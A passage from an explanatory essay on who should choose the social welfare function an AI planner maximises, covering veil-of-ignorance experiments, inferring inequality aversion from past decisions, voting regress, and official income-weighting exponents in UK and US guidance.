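| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. If half of the informed participants had chosen that principle, about 72% of those behind the veil would have done so. The estimate of 9.3 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6), so the two large studies give a better estimate of the size of the effect.

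Weidinger and colleagues report that most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, includes a chart showing the share as almost 75%.

### Did the choices last?

After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new position and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative answers came from people who had benefited from their first choice but would no longer benefit from it in their new position. The table shows how many of them repeated their choice in the second study.

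| First choice | Repeated it, behind the veil | Repeated it, position known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Choices to help the worst-off lasted better if people had made them behind the veil, but choices to maximise the harvest didn't. With both kinds of choice taken together, people behind the veil were more likely to repeat their choices in the first and third studies, but there was no significant difference in the fourth and fifth.

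Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that the veil leads people to principles they can endorse on reflection, but part of the gap between 66% and 30% has a simpler explanation. Many informed participants in poor fields probably chose to help the worst-off because it benefited them, so they had a reason to switch when they moved to a rich field. Nobody behind the veil could choose for that reason, so those who chose this principle were more likely to believe in it already. The second round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking to a principle.

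The researchers also looked at participants' reasons. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political views. This counts against the idea that people were only insuring themselves against a bad position. But participants gave their reasons after choosing and seeing the results, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they had made for another reason. In the fourth study, participants still favoured the worst-off when they knew no other person would benefit, which suggests that concern for other players can't be the whole explanation.

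### How the question was framed

The experiments measure which of two principles people choose when a veil of ignorance keeps them from knowing which will benefit them. The fifth study suggests that wording matters a great deal. Its participants saw the same charts of who would get what, but with neutral labels instead of descriptions. Gabriel and McKee write that people behind the veil preferred to help the disadvantaged in all five studies, but in the fifth their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who knew their position. The word "disadvantaged" may have helped people recognise a moral question, or it may have led them to guess the answer the researchers wanted.

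People's answers also depend on the type of question. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021), a survey of earlier experiments, reports that people's preferences behind a veil differ from those they express as a social planner deciding for others. It also reports that many people reject the Pigou-Dalton principle and care a lot about where income differences come from. Players in the harvesting game got their fields by chance, which is probably the situation where helping the worst-off is easiest to support. Participants might have answered differently if the players with few trees had chosen to work less.

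Offering people only two principles also reveals little about how much priority they give to the worst-off. Someone who picks policy C (5, 5, 6) over policy A (1, 9, 20) from the earlier tables could be following maximin, or alpha-fairness with any α above about 1.1. Most people with an α in that range would prefer B (4, 8, 12) if it were available. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles, such as a guaranteed minimum combined with maximisation, which have done well in other experiments.

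*Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), by two of the researchers, describes the study as a proof of concept with a relatively small number of online participants in the UK. The veil concealed people's positions in the game, but not their nationality, education or moral upbringing, so participants elsewhere might choose differently.

### Recovering a formula from a policymaker's decisions

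A designer could also infer the objective from a policymaker's past decisions. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, assume that a policymaker ranks outcomes by a power mean and ask whether past decisions can reveal which power mean it is. In one version of the problem, the policymaker gives each outcome a welfare score. In the other, which is closer to ordinary decision-making, the policymaker only says which of two outcomes is better.

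A small example shows how either kind of data can identify α. Suppose an outcome gives two people utilities of 1 and 9. Its power mean is 5 when α is 0, 4 when α is 0.5 and 3 when α is 1. If the policymaker weights the two people equally and gives the outcome a score of 3, then α must be 1. Comparisons narrow the range more gradually:

- A policymaker who prefers (4, 4) to (1, 9) has an α above 0.5.
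- A policymaker who also prefers (1, 9) to (3, 3) has an α below 1.

If the policymaker might weight people unequally, the designer needs more data. A policymaker who prefers (1, 9) to (4, 4) may care little about inequality, or may care more about the second person. Seeing how the same policymaker ranks (9, 1) against (4, 4) would help distinguish the two explanations.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that power means are learnable with "polynomial sample complexity" from both kinds of data, even if the data are noisy. Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. "Polynomial" means that this number grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities that make the problem harder. If it grew exponentially, the task would quickly become infeasible. But a designer can't infer from the growth rate alone whether fifty decisions are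 enough or fifty thousand.

The usefulness of the data also depends on which choices the policymaker faced. A hundred decisions between (4, 4) and (1, 9) would only show whether α is above or below 0.5, however consistent they were. Researchers can pick more informative choices if they are able to ask new questions, but not if they rely on historical records.

### What past decisions can't separate

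Inference from decisions finds the formula that best reproduces a policymaker's choices, given the analyst's figures for utility, so if those figures are wrong, the formula will be wrong too. A policymaker who adds up utilities and believes that utility is the logarithm of income makes the same choices as one who maximises the Nash welfare of incomes. An analyst who treats income as utility will therefore infer an α of 1, while one who uses the logarithm will infer 0. A designer who applied the first analyst's result to utilities measured as the logarithm of income would give the worse-off more priority than the policymaker intended.

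The past decisions may also have been mistakes, or the policymaker may have had less choice than the records suggest. Imagine a housing minister who picks (1, 9) over (4, 4) because a court has blocked the second plan. If the analyst doesn't know about the court, the minister will seem to care little about inequality. Random errors tend to cancel out as the data accumulate, but if a constraint or prejudice pushes every decision in the same direction, more data will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong α.

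Even a perfect reconstruction would describe the policymaker's values, which the people affected may not share. It would help predict the policymaker's next decision or check whether decisions are consistent, but using it as an objective requires a separate argument that those values should continue to guide decisions.

### Fitting the weights to what governments did

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) applies the AI Economist's framework to US policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers built a simulation that combines the spread of the disease with the economy, and calibrated it to real data. They used reinforcement learning to train policies in the simulation and compared the results under a range of objectives, since measures that protect public health can harm the economy.

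A designer who wants a single objective from such a range can calibrate that as well, by finding the weights on health and the economy under which a government's actual policy looks best. Suppose a state had three options, with invented scores for each outcome, and the objective is

W = a × health + (1 − a) × economy

| Policy | Health | Economy | Ranks first when a is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
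| Stay open | 2 | 9 | below 0.33 |
| Close partly | 6 | 7 | between 0.33 and 0.71 |
| Close fully | 8 | 2 | above 0.71 |

If the state closed partly, the designer infers that a is between 0.33 and 0.71. Choosing a value in that range requires more decisions or a further assumption. If the state chose a policy that was worse on both measures than one of these options, no weight makes that policy optimal, and the designer can only look for the weight that fits best.

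This procedure measures the priorities that would justify a past policy, so it turns past policy into the goal. Suppose officials gave health and the economy equal weight but underestimated the disease, believing that staying open would score 6 on health when the true score was 2. They would have stayed open, expecting a total score of 7.5, against 6.5 for closing partly. A designer who calibrates the objective using the true figures will infer that a is below 0.33, as if the officials had cared little about health. A planner trained on that weight will recommend staying open again, even with the correct figures. With the officials' real priorities and the same figures, it would have recommended closing partly.

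Constraints have the same effect. A governor who lacked the legal power to close businesses, or the money to support their workers, would look like one who put the economy first. If the designer fits a separate weight for each state, the planner will give less protection to people whose states protected them less in the past, whatever the reason.

An objective calibrated to past policy is also a poor standard for judging that policy. If the fitted weight makes past policy optimal in the simulation, no planner can score higher there. If a planner does score higher, either the weight didn't fully account for the government's choices, or the planner had information or options the government lacked.

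## Who is entitled to choose

Votes, experiments and past decisions can supply an objective, but somebody still has to decide whose votes to count or which policymaker to copy. That person might pick a sensible welfare function and still have no right to impose it on others. The main candidates for making the choice are the system's builders, philosophers with a good argument, the people affected, and elected governments.

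### The builders

By default, the people who build a system choose its social welfare function. Hall and colleagues write that control engineers increasingly have to make assumptions about what society wants, and that their design choices so far are "largely driven by industry norms and conventions". Zheng and colleagues list the designer's freedom to choose any policy objective as an advantage of the AI Economist.

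The argument for letting builders choose is strongest for small decisions. Hall and colleagues point out that a control system usually shares out one resource, such as today's electricity, again and again, so later decisions can make up for earlier ones. They use this to explain why welfare functions are easier to apply to a power grid than to a whole society, but it is also a reason not to put every controller to a public vote. Builders also know what their sensors can measure, and a customer who dislikes the result can sometimes go elsewhere.

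Customers often can't switch to another grid, because a household usually has only one connection. Small losses also add up if the same household at the end of the line bears them every day. Knowing how to make a system maximise a formula doesn't make an engineer an authority on whether one household's loss is worth another's gain.

In their ethics statement, Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future, larger version of the AI Economist to increase inequality and then hide the decision behind its results. They add that a simulation could give biased advice if it underrepresented some communities or types of worker, whether through ignorance or malice. Before publishing, they sent the paper and a risk assessment to two outside reviewers, a law dean and an AI specialist at the World Economic Forum, who agreed it was safe to publish. They also wrote a public summary and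 committed to releasing the simulation and sample training code.

These precautions help outsiders find out what a planner is maximising, but don't give them any part in choosing it. Leaving them out is reasonable for research that isn't meant to be applied to a real economy. A tax authority that deployed such a planner would need a better answer to the question of who should choose its objective.

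### Philosophical argument

If one welfare function is correct, perhaps the builder should find it and use it. Most people would think it wrong for a majority to vote to neglect a minority, even if the votes were counted honestly, so there seem to be standards that don't depend on votes. The premises of Harsanyi's theorem are standards of this kind, and anyone who accepts them has to accept a weighted sum of individual utilities, even if most people prefer something else.

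But well-informed people reject the premises, as Diamond did. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed even about what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right about what to do doesn't by itself give a person authority over others, and he calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy. Even a designer with a perfect argument for Nash welfare would owe an explanation to people who have to live under it and reasonably doubt the argument.

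Iason Gabriel starts from this kind of disagreement in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral theory. He considers three ways to find such principles: looking for ones that different traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance; and combining people's views using social choice methods.

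Gabriel's proposal avoids imposing one group's morality on everyone, but it probably won't determine a formula. People who agree on human rights can still disagree about whether α should be 1 or 2. Shared principles are more useful for ruling formulas out. For example, few people would endorse an objective that rewards a planner for harming the richest person when nobody else gains.

### The people affected

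Another answer is that the people who will live with a system should choose its objective. They bear the consequences and know things about their own lives that designers don't. Hall and colleagues also cite research showing that people's acceptance of a decision depends on how it was made as well as on who gets what.

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues apply this idea to language models in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Developers train these models on human judgements that conflict. Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice, the field that studies voting and other ways of combining preferences, is well suited to working out how developers should handle the conflicts. Developers who don't draw on it still combine people's judgements, but without examining the rule they are using.

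Social choice has several procedures with different faults. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes two in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the first, participants vote separately on each two-option decision the system will face. In the second, the designer draws one participant at random and follows that person's preferences throughout.

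Both procedures remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the first does so by ignoring how much people care. Suppose two people would each gain 1 unit of utility from an option and a third would lose 5. The option wins by two votes to one, although it lowers total utility by 3. A procedure that used people's reports of how strongly they felt could protect the third person, but it would also give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

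The same paper shows how to maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any person or group. The mathematics takes each person's weight and the size of the cap as given, so somebody has to choose them. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that designers must decide at the start whose views count, how to measure those views, and how to combine them, and that they can't leave these decisions to the AI. The Democratic AI researchers, for example, had themselves decided whose views counted when they formed the groups.

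### The regress

Baum's third decision leads to a regress, because a vote on which welfare function to use also combines preferences, so the voters must already have chosen a rule for combining them. Suppose nine people rank three formulas as follows.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Utilitarian sum | Nash welfare | Maximin |
| 3 | Maximin | Nash welfare | Utilitarian sum |
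| 2 | Nash welfare | Maximin | Utilitarian sum |

Each formula wins under one of three ordinary voting procedures. The utilitarian sum wins if the formula with the most first choices is chosen. In a run-off, Nash welfare drops out after the first round and its two supporters switch to maximin, which beats the sum by 5 to 4. In head-to-head votes, Nash welfare wins, beating the sum by 5 to 4 and maximin by 6 to 3.

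The nine can't settle this by voting on the procedure first. If they can foresee the results, they will rank the procedures by the formula each one produces. The four who favour the sum, for example, will rank the first procedure highest, head-to-head voting second and the run-off last. The pattern of preferences is therefore the same as before, and a vote under each procedure would select that same procedure. At some point, somebody has to adopt a procedure without a vote that settles the matter.

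One reply is that a procedure can be legitimate without being uniquely correct. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that people who disagree about justice still need to make some decisions together, and he defends majority voting because it gives each person's view equal respect. On this view, the nine voters can adopt a run-off without proving that it is the best procedure, as long as it treats them as equals and they can use it again if they change their minds.

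This reply succeeds against the demand for a perfect starting point, but it depends heavily on how the group came to use the procedure. Suppose the nine had used run-offs for years to settle other questions. The four who wanted the sum would then have a good reason to accept maximin, even if they thought it was the wrong choice. Now suppose instead that a company polls the nine, sees the table and announces that the formula with the most first choices will win. The company would then have chosen the result, even if it counted every vote honestly. Most AI developers that consult the public are closer to the second case, because they have to design a new procedure and can often guess what it will produce.

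### Elected governments

Another reply to the regress is that constitutions already stop it in practice. Countries have legislatures, courts and rules for changing the law, and most officials follow these rules without first asking for a vote on the voting method. Unlike the companies and philosophers considered so far, an elected government that sets the objective for a tax planner is using authority it already has over taxes, and voters can remove it.

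A constitution can be in force without being just, and many have denied the vote to much of the population. Existing constitutions also cover some systems much better than others. A national tax-planning AI is subject to one government, but a language model that allocates work in fifty countries is subject to fifty, and their instructions may conflict.

Governments also tend to leave the formula open. In the solar example, Hall and colleagues note that laws sometimes require grid operators to maximise renewable generation, which points to the utilitarian sum. They also note that European rules require non-discriminatory access to the grid, which they connect with equal curtailment. An operator subject to both requirements still has to decide how to reconcile them. Legislators have rarely voted on anything as specific as α, but officials have issued guidance on cost-benefit analysis that is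 nearly that specific.

### Official weights in Britain

The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* is mandatory guidance for departments that propose significant public spending. It includes a formula for weighting gains and losses according to the income of the group that receives them:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. A pound for a group with half the median income then counts as £2.46, and a pound for a group with twice the median counts as 41p. Alpha-fairness with α = 1.3 gives the same weights for small changes in income.

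The UK government describes 1.3 as an estimate of how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, based on a review of international evidence. If it is only an estimate, economists should choose it. But Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that there is no objective method for comparing wellbeing between people. He writes that the available estimates all need strong assumptions, so the choice of weights is a matter of judgement. If he is right, ministers should take responsibility for the number instead of presenting it as a finding.

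The UK's own figures give Hammitt some support. HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance on discounting future benefits, *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, uses 1.0 for a closely related quantity, the rate at which extra consumption loses value. It also lists published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Using two numbers may be defensible, since income differs from consumption and comparing people at one time differs from comparing generations, but it would still be hard to claim that both follow from the evidence.

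The guidance leaves the final decision to people. Analysts must show weighted results beside unweighted ones, and decision makers are supposed to consider risks, effects on public finances and benefits that have no monetary value. The UK government says that the Green Book doesn't set objectives or make policy decisions. A trained planner can't compare weighted and unweighted results, because its reward is a single number. The British precedent therefore supports letting public bodies set weights for advice more strongly than it supports letting a system act on those weights automatically.

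### Official weights in the United States

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 version had no income weights. In November 2023, under President Biden, OMB issued a new version with a weighting formula like the British one and an exponent of 1.4. Agencies could choose whether to use the weights, which *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) describes as one of several new options.

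The new version applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump had ordered the change on 31 January in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which also reinstated the 2003 version. The order is about reducing the cost of regulation and doesn't mention distributional weights. At least one agency had tried the weights before OMB rescinded the new version. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a Washington Center for Equitable Growth brief that supports weighting, describes what it calls the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The brief was written by someone who worked on that analysis in 2024.

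The next table shows how much the parameter can matter. A hypothetical regulation costs people with twice the median income 100 million in total, and benefits people with half the median income by either 60 million or 20 million.

| Exponent | Where officials use or used it | Net benefit if the poorer group gains 60 million | Net benefit if it gains 20 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no weights) | US, before the 2023 revision and since February 2025 | −40 | −80 |
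| 1.0 | UK, for discounting only | +70 | −10 |
| 1.3 | UK, for distributional weights | +107 | +9 |
| 1.4 | US, optional under the 2023 version | +120 | +15 |

In the first case, any exponent above about 0.37 makes the regulation worthwhile, so the important decision is whether to use weights at all. An American agency that used them could have justified the regulation in 2024 but not a year later on the same evidence. In the second case, the two British numbers would lead to opposite conclusions.

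Critics of the 2023 version questioned both its content and its authority. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* objects that weighting could lead to unequal protection from fatal risks. If people's willingness to pay for safety rises in proportion to their income, someone with twice the median income would pay twice as much. But with a weight of 0.38, that person's safety would count only 76% as much as that of someone on the median income. OMB assumed that the higher willingness to pay and the lower weight cancel out.

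Kenkel, an economist who commented on the draft, complained that it departed from standard cost-benefit analysis and was the work of a committee with backgrounds in economics, law and politics. This mixture is a fault if the weights are a technical matter, but it seems an advantage if they are partly ethical. OMB also invited public comments and published a response to them (OMB, 2023), so the process was more open than most choices of a reward function.

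Someone who believes in democratic authority can regard the reversal as the system working properly, because voters replaced the government and the new government changed the policy. But probably few of them were voting about an exponent in official guidance. An AI planner trained in 2024 with an exponent of 1.4 would have kept applying the previous government's priorities until somebody retrained it. Elected governments can have real control over such a planner only if changing its objective is reasonably quick and cheap.

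### Disclosure as a minimum

Whoever chooses, other people need to know what the choice was. Hall and colleagues propose a design procedure with four steps:

1. Identify the possible outcomes and each agent's utility (in their terms, its cost).
2. Decide which comparisons between agents' utilities are meaningful, which limits the formulas available.
3. Set the formula's parameters, such as weights, a benchmark or an inequality term, and justify them.
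4. Find the best outcome, and report the comparability assumption, the formula and its parameters as part of the design specification.

This would make a good minimum rule for disclosure if the report also included the utilities. In the solar example, an operator could state that it weights all households' losses equally because they have identical panels and pay the same tariff. A household on a different tariff would then have a specific claim to challenge.

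The rule would also expose misleading labels. Zheng and colleagues describe one of their objectives as a balance between equality and productivity. Under the rule, they would have to publish the weight on each agent's coins, and readers could see that the richest agent's coins have a weight of zero. TaxAgent couldn't comply, because it gives its planner no formula.

An accurate statement of the formula can still mislead people about how a system will treat them. In another of Hall and colleagues' simulations, a controller manages energy for households with batteries. It plans several hours ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. When the researchers reduced the capacity of a power line, the initial maximin plan spread the burden across all the households. But as the controller kept replanning, the household with the largest load behind that line ended up with an even bigger cost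 increase than under the utilitarian sum. The total cost was also 13% higher. The statement "we protect the worst-off household" would have described the formula accurately but not the result, so operators should also publish what each group actually receives.

Disclosing the formula also doesn't reveal who is missing from the simulation. A planner that weights everyone in the simulation equally still gives no weight to workers its designers left out. This is one reason Zheng and colleagues want any policy built on such simulations to have code that outsiders can inspect. Disclosure also doesn't give anyone the power to change the objective, so a household that learns its losses count half as much as its neighbour's still needs a regulator, a court or a vote to change the weighting.
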